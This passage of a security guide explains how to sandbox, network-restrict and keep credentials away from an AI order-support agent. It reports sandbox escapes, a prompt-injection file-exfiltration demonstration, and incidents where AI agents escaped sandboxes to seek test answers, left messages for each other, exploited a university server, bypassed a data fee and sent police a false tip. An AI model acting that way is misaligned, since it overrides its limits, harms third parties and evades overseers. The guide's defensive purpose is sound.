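Even strong isolation can fail if the host shares too much with the sandbox. Mounting a folder makes it visible inside the sandbox, and Cowork can mount one as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The no-delete mode stops the agent from removing a user's documents in a mistaken clean-up, but the agent can still overwrite their contents. Read-only is the right default for anything the agent doesn't need to change. NVIDIA advises deployers to avoid mounts where they can and to keep any others narrow in scope.

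The sandbox must also be unable to write to any file that something outside it will later execute. Many settings files can start programs, including those that a command line, code editor or version-control tool reads when it opens. NVIDIA's red team found that an agent with only a file-writing tool could often get code to run this way. The team recommends confining writes to a non-executable workspace and preventing the environment from editing its own configuration.

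Research on coding agents suggests that this is a common weakness. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven ways past the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case the agent wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it or acted on it. They group the failures under four causes:

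- The rules allowed everything by default and listed exceptions, and the list was incomplete.
- Programs on the host executed settings from the project folder.
- A list of safe commands approved them by name, without considering their arguments.
- The agent could reach a privileged service on the host, which then did the work for it.

The vendors fixed five of the seven. Google rated the two in Antigravity as less serious because they were hard to exploit. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports the researchers' reply that an attacker only needs a developer to trust a poisoned project, which they consider an everyday risk. The researchers work for Pillar, which sells a product that monitors these handovers between agent and host, but the fixes suggest that most of the findings were sound.

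A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. If the software checks a path before it follows the link, a link inside the permitted folder can pass the check and still lead to a file outside it. Anthropic's rule is to find the real destination first and then check it. The same rule applies when the harness collects results from a sandbox, because the program inside could have left a link where the harness expects a file.

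Finally, each sandbox should be used for only one task. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the Kubernetes server platform, warns that a sandbox shared by successive users lets material from one session affect the next. In the shop, a hostile ticket could leave behind an altered library that the next customer's refund script then loads. Operators sometimes start a pool of sandboxes in advance to save time, which is safe as long as each one is destroyed after a single task.

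*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) combines most of these rules in an open-source system for coding agents. Each job gets a new Firecracker microVM with a read-only system disk, and anything written outside the workspace stays in memory and disappears with the microVM. The workspace is a copy that leaves out common credential files. The agent's changes come back as a patch, and a separate service must approve each file before the host applies it. The software is a first version and doesn't yet run Firecracker's "jailer", an extra sandbox around the hypervisor process, so it is more useful as an example design than as software to install without review.

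### Settings that took effect before the user granted trust

Claude Code prompts the user to confirm that they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which allowed code to run before the user had agreed. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could specify a program to run. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project only to review it could therefore end up running the stranger's code.

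The trust prompt worked as designed but came too late. Anthropic fixed each case by ignoring the project's settings until the user accepts the prompt. The decision to accept still matters. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) summarises research by the monitoring company Datadog in which a trusted project's configuration could influence OpenAI's Codex before the user typed anything.

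The shop's agent has no trust prompt, but it could fail in the same way. If the harness used each ticket's attachments as its working folder and looked there for settings, a customer could supply the harness's settings. The harness should load settings only from the shop's own release and treat everything in a ticket as data.

### Escapes reported in 2026

Anthropic reviewed its incidents in May 2026 and concluded that the failures were in parts it had added itself: the start-up code described above and a network filter. The standard parts had held. Hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have withstood years of attack. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product for isolating code, also had a flaw in its network filter. A deployer should therefore use established components where they exist and spend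 most of its review time on the code that connects them.

A later escape weakened the other half of the lesson. In July, researchers at Accomplish AI got Claude Cowork out of its virtual machine and onto the host Mac, according to SC Magazine UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. The agent could read and write files well outside the shared folder. *Researchers Walk an AI Agent Out of Its Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a Linux kernel bug combined with four gaps in the sandbox's design. Linux is a highly standard component, but the bug alone was not enough to reach the host.

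A harder test came in August, when Dinaburg (2026, *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*) asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI security model, to break out of a QEMU virtual machine on a Linux computer. Dinaburg counts three escapes, although the first, which used a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel, crashed the machine and never worked cleanly. After an update, the model got out through flaws whose fixes had not reached that version of Linux. Dinaburg then rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source, and the model found several previously unreported flaws.

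The conditions favoured the model, which had an explicit instruction to escape and could work for about 12 hours. The host also ran with some processor protections switched off, and QEMU has many more virtual devices than Firecracker. A refund script that runs for a few seconds gives a model no comparable chance to search for flaws. But an attacker could prepare an exploit elsewhere and try to get it into a script, so the shop still has to install security updates quickly. Dinaburg's result also supersedes AISI's finding that models escaped only through disclosed flaws.

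In July, AI agents carried out the most serious sandbox escape of the year without being asked to. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, with some safeguards switched off, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out through an internal service that supplied software packages. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, to try to find answers to their test.

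According to OpenAI's technical report, two agents gained full control of the virtual machine running their containers. Network controls then stopped one of them from reaching the internet, until it found a way through the package service. Agents in separate sandboxes had also been leaving messages for each other in that service, because all of them could write to it.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with network controls at the sandbox and independent controls around the wider cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach. These measures are meant to prevent any single failure from letting code escape. A small business can apply the same principle by assuming that a script will occasionally escape and making sure it can reach very little when it does.

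### A specification for the order-support agent's scripts

The shop's scripts add up prices and apply discounts. They need a few numbers from the order and return a few more, so a strict specification is practical. The numerical limits below are starting values for the shop to adjust.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Environment | A new Firecracker microVM for each script, destroyed afterwards; gVisor if the hosting provider can't run virtual machines |
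| Host | A machine used only for sandboxes, with security updates installed promptly and no payment key or customer database |
| Software | A fixed interpreter and libraries on a read-only disk; no installation of packages |
| Input | One read-only file with the order's items, quantities, prices and discounts; no names, addresses or ticket text |
| Working space | 50 MB held in memory, which no program outside the sandbox reads |
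| Output | One file of at most 10 KB with the refund in pence and a breakdown by item; the harness rejects links and any other format |
| Network and credentials | None |
| Shared services | None, including package services and control services on the host |
| Limits | 10 seconds, one processor core, 256 MB of memory and 20 processes |
| Failure | The ticket goes to a member of staff; the harness never runs the script anywhere else |

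The agent loop stays outside the microVM, as it now does in Cowork. The harness creates the input file from the order record, so the model can't add other data to it. The model could still copy ticket text into the script, which is one reason for the strict output format. The PDF reader runs in a separate microVM set up the same way, which takes one attachment and returns plain text. This separation prevents a malicious attachment from altering the refund calculation directly, although the extracted text still reaches the model.

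Suppose a customer bought a £38 kettle and two £12 mugs with a 10% discount, and only the kettle arrived broken. The script should return 3,420 pence, or £34.20. The harness checks that this is a whole number of pence no greater than the £55.80 the customer paid, then passes it to the model. If an injected instruction led the model to write a script that returned 5,580 instead, the sandbox would still run it and the check would pass. The harness can catch a wrong total by recalculating it for the items named in the breakdown, but it can't verify whether the mugs were broken too.

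## Restricting where the agent can send data

The order-support agent's scripts and PDF reader have no network access, but the harness outside their sandboxes has to reach the payment provider, the email service and the company that hosts the model. The shop therefore needs an egress allowlist that lets the harness connect to these three and denies every other destination by default.

Besides preventing leaks, these restrictions can help keep attackers out. NVIDIA points out that an outbound connection can give an attacker direct access to the environment where the agent runs, bypassing the model.

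### How a proxy decides

A firewall compares the numerical address and port of each connection with its rules. Cloud services often change their numerical addresses or share them among customers, so a deployer usually adds a proxy, a server that makes connections for other programs and can apply rules to names. When the harness needs the payment provider, four things happen:

1. The harness sends the proxy the name and port of the destination.
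2. The proxy compares them with the allowlist and refuses the connection if no entry matches.
3. The proxy looks up the numerical address itself. It refuses if an outside name leads to a machine on the shop's internal network.
4. The proxy opens the connection and logs the destination, the time and the amount of data.

The firewall has to block every route except the proxy, because a malicious library can ignore a setting that directs programs to the proxy. The block has to cover all protocols and both the old and new forms of internet address (IPv4 and IPv6). NVIDIA recommends enforcing the restrictions at every network boundary the agent touches, using controls the agent can't access. For the shop, that means a proxy on a separate machine whose list only named staff can change. If the proxy stops working, the agent should lose its connections.

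The log is especially useful when code runs in a virtual machine. Anthropic found that companies' security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine that Claude Cowork uses.

### Encrypted traffic, name lookups and redirects

Almost all of this traffic uses TLS, the standard encryption for web connections. A proxy that forwards TLS without decrypting it can usually read the destination's name, and it can measure how much data passes and when. It can't read the path (the part of a web address after the host name), the account or the contents. For example, it could allow connections to a payment provider but couldn't distinguish a refund from any other request. The name is not fully reliable either, because large hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines, and the name outside the encryption may differ from the site requested inside it.

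An intercepting proxy can check the contents of encrypted requests. It presents its own certificate, which the shop has configured the harness to trust, and decrypts each request. It then applies its rules and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. Some software accepts only the destination's own certificate and will stop working behind the proxy. The proxy also handles customer data and credentials in readable form, so it needs as much protection as the systems that store them.

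Name lookups can leak data before any connection exists. The domain name system (DNS) turns a name into a numerical address, and a query about an unfamiliar name normally goes to a server chosen by the domain's owner. Text hidden in the name can reach that owner even if the proxy would have refused the connection. The shop should block the harness from using DNS directly and have the proxy look up only names on the allowlist.

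A redirect is a response that sends the requesting program to a different address. If the harness follows the redirect through the proxy, the proxy checks the new address like any other. But if an outside service fetches pages for the agent, that service follows the redirect and the shop's proxy never receives the second request, so the service has to check every address along the way.

### What an allowlist entry grants

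Default-deny egress stops the simplest leaks, including the one in an internal phishing exercise at Anthropic, where data went to an outside address. It offers much less protection when the destination is on the allowlist, because listing an address permits every function available there, including any that store data for other account holders. If the shop listed a cloud storage service so that its agent could download product manuals, the agent could also upload files to a stranger's account there.

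Claude Cowork had this weakness. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released it as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how a user's documents could leave the virtual machine. The machine blocked almost all outbound traffic, but it had to allow traffic to Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, because Cowork can't function without it.

In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file of the kind people find online. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload a loan document through the API. The proxy allowed the request because the destination was on its list. The attacker's account then held a file with financial figures and partial social security numbers, and no step had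 required a person's approval.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration, but the more resistant Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate test. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the flaw in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor reports that Anthropic acknowledged it but did not fix it. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI suppliers, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but Anthropic's account confirms how the leak worked.

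Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", having previously treated the list as a filter on destinations. Its fix was an intercepting proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to the API only if it carries the token issued to that machine for its session, so a key hidden in a document no longer works. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers could not tell a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's software.

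A proxy inside the virtual machine presumably would not survive if the agent took full control of that machine. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would, because they operate outside the guest kernel. The shop runs its own network, so it can put the proxy outside the virtual machine and identify each sender by the connection its requests arrive on.

### Finer rules and their costs

Anthropic's fix is a rule about accounts. A proxy can also apply rules based on a request's method (whether it reads or writes), path, size, or a label that records how sensitive the data is. All of these except size usually require interception.

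| Rule | What it can stop | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Uploads to a stranger's account at a permitted service | Data placed where outsiders can read it in the deployer's own account | Little upkeep, but work stops if the key changes and the rule doesn't |
| Method | Uploads and most form submissions | Data carried in the address of a read request | Little upkeep; breaks services that use write requests for searches |
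| Path | Functions the agent doesn't need | Misuse of the functions it does need | Needs an update whenever the supplier changes its interface |
| Size | Bulk copying | Passwords, keys and short records | Needs tuning; blocks some legitimate attachments |
| Data label | Sensitive data going to an unsuitable destination | Data that loses its label when the model rewrites it | Somebody has to label every source; cautious labels block ordinary work |

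A read-only web tool can still leak private data if the data is in an address it requests, because the address reaches the server at the other end. Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, tested the tool that claude.ai uses to fetch web pages, which Anthropic designed to be read-only. To prevent such leaks, Anthropic let the tool open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned, as Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. Paul still found a gap, through which Claude sent out Paul's name, employer and answers to security questions.

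Limits on message size can also let sensitive data through. If a customer's name and address take up about 100 bytes, a 10 KB message can hold about 100 of them, and a payment key needs far less space. A limit per message should therefore be combined with a daily limit on the total amount sent.

Data labels would add little in the shop. Anything the model reads can affect its later output, so a safe rule has to label the whole session once any customer data enters it. The first ticket contains customer data, so from then on the rule would always permit the same few destinations. Labels are more useful for an agent that handles public material in some sessions and confidential material in others.

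There is little evidence on how many tasks network rules break. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) reports informal tests of Claude Code over two days in September. Claude Code checks each site's host name against a blocklist that Anthropic maintains, and it refused to send any request to Reddit, the BBC, The Economist or The Verge. Some other sites rejected Claude themselves. A request can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the deployer's own rules, and logging the reason for each refusal can stop staff from loosening a rule that wasn't the cause. An allowlist would break far more of a research agent's work than this blocklist did, because it blocks every site not on the list.

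For the shop, rules on account and path are worth the upkeep because it has few destinations and their interfaces change slowly.

### Workarounds on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of behaviour on 9 October, in cases that involved no attacker. Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a fetch tool.

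Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for an analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server. Claude Mythos 5 obtained a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

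The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model sent it on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. It considers the real-world impact minimal and knows of no case that involved customer data. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the report gives no count of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so nobody can calculate how often this happens. The report is also Anthropic's account of its own models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators with employee-like access examine whether a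 developer's internal agents can bypass their restrictions.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, its new tooling blocked every case in the report, though this was a fairly easy test because Anthropic already knew the cases. Anthropic is also moving internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic's computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default.

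Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier safeguard, a classifier that stops a task when a model unexpectedly obtains internet access. That safeguard addressed a different problem, because the test that produced the police tip was supposed to use live pages, so internet access was expected.

A plain list of permitted sites that included the police site would not have stopped that tip either. A ban on write requests probably would have stopped it, and a rule that rejects unknown tokens could have stopped the database query. A deployer whose agent must browse the open web should consider both rules. The order-support agent does not need to browse, so the shop can block its web access entirely.

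### The allowlist for the order-support agent

Five entries are enough. New software arrives through the shop's release process, so the agent never contacts a package repository.

| Destination | Why the agent needs it | What the proxy permits | What could still leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model runs there | Model requests under the shop's key; no file storage, web search or page fetching | All ticket and order text in the model's input |
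| Payment provider | `issue_refund` | The refund path on the shop's account | Order numbers, amounts and reason codes; money on false claims, up to the daily limit |
| Email service | `send_email` | The sending path on the shop's account; one recipient, plain text, no attachments, at most 10 KB | Anything in the model's input |
| Order and ticket systems | `read_ticket` and `read_order` | Read requests only | Nothing beyond the shop, apart from what the other entries allow |
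| Log store | Staff need a record that the agent can't change | New entries only | Customer data, to anyone who can read the logs |

The model provider receives the most personal data, and no network rule can prevent that while the model runs elsewhere. The shop can send fewer fields from each order and use its contract to limit how long the provider keeps them. The ban on web search and page fetching matters because those requests would start from the provider's network and bypass the shop's proxy. Providers may allow these functions to be switched on in the body of an ordinary model request, so the proxy has to check the body as well as the path.

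Email is the most flexible way to send data out. The authorisation layer checks that the recipient matches the address on the order, but the proxy checks only that there is one recipient. A compromised part of the harness that skipped the authorisation layer could therefore email anyone, one recipient at a time. The shop could prevent this with a small internal mailing service that accepts an order number and looks up the address itself. The harness would then need access only to that service. The proxy also would not stop a signed tool from leaking data to a permitted destination, so the shop has to vet any tool it gives network access.

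Messages should be plain text because many email programs load images automatically, and the address of an image can carry data to whoever hosts it. The mailing service should also reject links to any site except the shop's own.

A hostile ticket could still persuade the agent to email its refund rules to the customer who wrote the ticket. This should not expose other people's data, because the agent can read only that customer's orders. However, an attacker who has taken over a customer's account and changed the email address on an order could receive that customer's data. For a few days after any such change, the mailing service should hold the agent's messages for a member of staff to review.

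## Keeping keys, passwords and tokens away from the agent

The order-support agent's scripts run without credentials, but the harness still has to prove the shop's identity to the model provider, the payment provider, the email service and the order system. Most of these credentials work for anyone who has them, so a stolen copy lets a thief bypass the shop's other controls. The shop therefore needs a way for its agent to request a refund without holding the key that authorises the payment.

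### Where secrets leak

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key spreads after someone pastes it into a prompt or writes it into a tool's configuration. Copies end up in conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Most of these systems are designed to keep text and make it easy to find, so one careless paste is hard to undo.

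| Place | How a secret gets there | Who or what can then read it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts) | The deployment system sets them for the harness | Usually every program that the harness starts |
| Files | Developers put keys in settings files, start-up files and code repositories | Any program with access to the folder, and anyone who copies the repository |
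| Command-line caches | Tools save a login after its first use, and the command history keeps keys that someone typed | Any program running under the same user account |
| Logs | Software records full requests, error messages or command arguments | Staff, logging suppliers and any agent that reads the logs |
| The model's context | A tool prints a key, and the harness returns the output to the model | The model provider, and anyone who can get the agent to repeat it |
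| The agent's replies | The model repeats a key from its context | The recipient, who in the shop's case is a customer |

These leaks occur in real deployments. An audit described in *Caging the Agents* found keys in start-up files, in workspace settings and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read. NVIDIA's red team found tokens in code repositories, command histories and the files where command-line tools cache logins.

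Printed output is a bigger problem for agents than for ordinary software. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. (A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that extends what an agent can do.) They searched the code and text for risky handling of credentials, then ran the suspicious skills with fake credentials to see where the credentials went. They found leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1%. Carelessness was the cause in 437 of those skills, and 1,007 of the 1,371 careless leaks came from output such as debugging messages.

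A developer who prints a token while testing normally exposes it only on their own screen, but when an agent runs the same code, its harness puts the output in the model's context, where a user, or an attacker using an injected instruction, can ask for it. One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token and a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program uses to get new access tokens.

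### Why environment variables fail

Security guides have long recommended passing secrets to a service through environment variables, which keeps them off the disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the operator's own code runs in the container. A payment service, for instance, reads its key at start-up and then repeats the same few operations.

An agent that can run commands breaks that assumption. Programs normally inherit the environment variables of whatever started them, and standard commands display those variables. Anyone who can influence which commands the agent runs can therefore have it read any keys stored in them. Removing the variables before each command is a weak fix, because other processes under the same account may still hold copies. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this problem in its automation service, where every process in a virtual machine could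 by default read the keys in environment variables and configuration files.

According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's hosted agent service at first ran Claude-written code in the same container as credentials. An attacker could obtain the tokens with just a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment, and could then have used them to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic moved the tokens to where code in the sandbox can't reach them.

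### Leaks through chat and from a phished employee

Blocking the network does not protect a secret that the model can read. NVIDIA's testers extracted credentials through the chat window despite tight egress controls. Over a long conversation, they gradually led agents to treat a secret as the cause of a technical fault, and the agents then included it in their replies.

Anthropic ran a related exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. The prompt asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, among routine set-up steps. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

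The 25 runs show that a model may offer almost no resistance when the harmful instruction comes from its own user, but they used a single prompt, so they don't measure how often phishing succeeds in general. Anthropic's classifiers look for actions that conflict with the user's intent, and here the user had apparently asked for the transfer. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic would have helped. The file limit is more important because NVIDIA's testers got secrets out without using the network directly.

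### How many credentials leak

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. It found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of them still worked. This is partly because popular set-up guides often tell users to put keys directly in these files. The most common working secrets were Google API keys and PostgreSQL connection strings. A connection string usually contains a password, so it can give access to anyone who can reach the database over the network.

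GitGuardian sells secret-detection tools, and its figures include only the secrets its detectors recognise. Internal repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and about 28% of incidents began outside repositories, in places such as Slack and Jira. Support desks have the same problem because staff and customers paste passwords into tickets.

It is less clear whether AI coding tools make people more careless. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public changes, but people may use Claude Code more for projects that need keys. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in 72% of their cases of keys written into code, but they don't give the share among skills without such keys for comparison.

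### A broker that makes the call itself

The most restrictive design gives the agent no credential and no general way to send authenticated requests. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, built a prototype of such a broker. For the shop's refunds, it would work like this:

1. The harness opens a session with the broker, and the operating system confirms which process is calling.
2. The harness asks for permission to refund one order. The broker checks its policy and returns a handle, a reference that works only in that session and has an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls.
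3. The harness submits the refund with the handle, a new sequence number, a single-use number and the time, which together prevent anyone from replaying an old request.
4. The broker checks the handle, then checks the request's destination, path, method and format.
5. The broker adds the payment key, calls the payment provider, removes any credentials from the response and records the result.

Jin and colleagues avoided a general-purpose proxy because it would give the agent too much control over where requests go and what they contain. For remote logins, their broker itself runs an approved command on the other machine, so the agent never gets a connection it could use for something else.

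An agent hijacked by an attacker can still request anything the broker's rules allow. It could pay false claims up to the daily limit, but it couldn't copy the key or use the payment provider's other functions.

The broker becomes a valuable target. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't control the machine the broker runs on, so the shop should put the broker on a different machine from the harness. Kodathala's gateway has a similar broker, which fills in a named secret only after the gateway has authorised the call, so a built-in tool that bypasses the gateway has no credential to use.

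### A proxy that adds the credential outside the sandbox

A coding agent runs many ordinary programs that build their own requests, and writing a broker operation for each one would take too long. A proxy suits these agents better:

1. The sandbox contains a placeholder where a program expects the key.
2. The program sends its request with the placeholder.
3. Outside the sandbox, the proxy checks the destination.
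4. If the destination is the one assigned to that key, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value and forwards the request.

OpenAI's *Shell* describes this arrangement for code that runs on OpenAI's servers. Docker's *Credentials* describes a version that can replace the placeholder anywhere in a request, including the body. In both, the proxy has to intercept encrypted requests to replace the placeholder.

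Kenney and colleagues tested a system of this kind in September 2026 with 16 checks, and it passed all of them. A request to GitHub succeeded even though they found no credential in the sandbox's environment variables, in the usual file locations or in the request as the program had prepared it. They also found none in the replies from three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive. They work for the company that makes the system, and they didn't test redirects or an attacker who controls an approved destination. One connection failed because the system put the key in a header and the provider expected it in the web address. No credential leaked, but a deployer should test each connection separately.

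A hijacked agent can do more damage through a proxy than through a narrow broker, because the proxy will authenticate any request the agent sends to the approved destination. If the payment key covers every order, the agent can read or refund every order. Kenney and colleagues score risks on a scale that runs up to 25. With the system in place, their score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but their score for a credential with excessive permissions falls only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements, but the ordering makes sense because hiding a key does not reduce what it can do.

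The shop can restrict the proxy with the account and path rules described under egress. The proxy should also remove credentials from responses, because an approved service that repeats request headers in its reply could send the real key back to the sandbox.

Zorz (2026), in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, interviewed Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, about how proxies go wrong. Thakker warns against sharing one credential among several agents, because the logs won't show which agent did what. He also points out that putting a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret.

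### A short-lived token for one task

In the third design the harness does hold a credential, but one that is worth very little. It relies on a workload identity, which is cryptographic proof of which program is running. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and OpenAI describe the main parts, which the shop could combine as follows:

1. The hosting platform checks the harness, for example where it runs and which release it is, and issues an identity credential that expires soon.
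2. When the agent starts on a ticket, the shop's systems create a task token that records the ticket, the customer and the permitted purpose.
3. The harness presents both to a token service and asks to refund a particular order.
4. The token service checks the policy and issues a token for that order, that action and a maximum amount, valid for ten minutes.
5. The service that makes refunds checks the token's signature, expiry, order and amount before it pays.

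The maximum amount has to come from something other than the model, because a hijacked agent could otherwise request a token with a higher limit. The shop can use the total that the harness recalculates from the order record.

Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents because the keys don't identify who is using them, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. They also require that the model never have access to any credential, even a short-lived one. Their document is a draft that an Internet Engineering Task Force working group has adopted and is still developing. Parts of it are already in use. For example, GitHub lets some agents authenticate to Anthropic or Google with a workload identity instead of an API key.

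A hijacked agent can use its token for the permitted refund and can ask for another token on the next ticket. Someone who copies a token can make the same refund until the token expires. Thakker recommends preventing this by tying the token to the machine that requested it. Kasselman and colleagues describe a way to do this, in which the harness signs each request with a private key that never leaves its machine.

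Anthropic warns against relying on narrow permissions alone, because that means guessing what an increasingly capable model can't do with a limited token. The shop should therefore keep even limited tokens out of the sandbox and the model's context.

If the payment provider accepts only a fixed API key, the shop can combine two of the designs. It can run a small refund service on a separate machine. The service holds the provider's key and accepts only ten-minute tokens from the harness. The mailing service can hold the email key in the same way, and the egress proxy can add the model provider's key to outgoing requests.

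### What a stolen credential could cost

The value of this work depends on what a thief could do with each credential. Suppose the alternative is a payment key that lasts 90 days and covers all orders. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The payment provider limits payouts from the shop's account to £5,000 a day, and a thief's program can reach that limit within minutes.
- The thief copies the credential halfway through its life, so the key has 45 days left and a ten-minute token has five minutes left.
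- The shop either notices after three days and cancels the credential at once, or never notices.
- The limited token allows a refund of £34.20 for the broken kettle.

| Stolen credential | Loss if the shop notices after three days | Loss if it never notices |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, all orders | 3 × £5,000 = £15,000 | 45 × £5,000 = £225,000 |
| Ten minutes, all orders | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| 90 days, one order, £34.20 cap | £34.20 | £34.20 |
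| Ten minutes, one order, £34.20 cap | £34.20 | £34.20 |

The shop would probably notice a loss of £5,000 a day well before day 45, although a patient thief could take less each day. The two middle rows show the effects of time and scope separately. A short lifetime limits the loss from a broad credential, but a fast program can still do a lot of damage in five minutes. The cap on order and amount reduces the loss most. A short lifetime is still useful for a capped token, because old tokens accumulate in logs and backups, and whoever finds an expired one can't use it.

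The table omits the shop's own limit of £1,000 a day. If the refund service enforces that limit, a thief with the provider's key can bypass it by going directly to the provider. The limit helps against an attacker who stays inside the harness and uses each new token as it arrives. That attacker could take up to £1,000 a day, so the shop still needs to detect intrusions even if its tokens are short-lived.

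A stolen key can expose payment records as well as money. If the shop takes 1,000 orders a day and the key can read a year of payments, a thief could copy 365,000 records on the first day, and cancelling the key would not erase those copies.

### Rotation, revocation and tokens that outlive their task

Rotation means replacing a credential on a schedule. If the shop replaced its payment key every 30 days, the loss in the undetected case would fall from £225,000 to £75,000, but the three-day loss would hardly change. To rotate without interruption, the shop creates a new key, loads it into the refund service, confirms that a refund works and then cancels the old key. This is much easier when only one service holds the key.

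Organisations often fail to replace keys even after a leak. GitGuardian retested secrets that had leaked and were valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. After a leak, the credential should be revoked before anyone deletes the exposed copy. Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed keys from their skills, the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code.

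Stopping an agent does not necessarily cancel its credentials. OpenAI warns that a token already issued to another service may remain valid after the task ends, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. A broker can refuse to issue new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire or are cancelled. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they will accept a cancelled token until it expires. The shop's refund tokens last ten minutes, so a cancelled one could work for at most that long.

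The shop should have the token service cancel any unused token when a ticket closes. The shop also needs to check for refresh tokens, which Thakker regards as long-lived secrets. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's protected store, so revoking the virtual machine's session token does not affect them.

### Scanning for secrets

Secret scanners search text for known key formats and for other strings that look like credentials. The best time to run one is before a developer's change enters the repository, since a key that never gets there needs no clean-up. Kenney and colleagues also recommend scanning prompts, chat input, tool definitions and logs. They advise removing authorisation headers, cookies and secrets in web addresses from logs, but keeping the connection name and the policy decision so that staff can still investigate.

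Scanners miss a good deal, partly because they may not recognise unusual key formats. They also can't automatically test every key they find, and GitGuardian reports that a team that prioritises only confirmed working keys would overlook 46% of critical secrets. The shop should therefore treat the password to its order system as urgent even if the scanner can't log in with it. For skills, scanning the code alone isn't enough, because in 76.3% of Chen and colleagues' cases the leak became apparent only when they examined the instructions and the code together.

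The shop can borrow their method of testing with fake credentials. It can run the agent on sample tickets with fake keys that each contain a unique marker, then search the logs, the model's context and the outgoing emails for those markers. Any match shows which key leaked and where it ended up.

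## Checking signatures and build records before software runs

The harness, the egress proxy and the refund service that holds the shop's payment key are all software. Anyone who can alter a release of one of these programs can remove its controls. The shop therefore needs an admission gate, an automatic check that determines whether a piece of software may run in production.

### Digests and signatures

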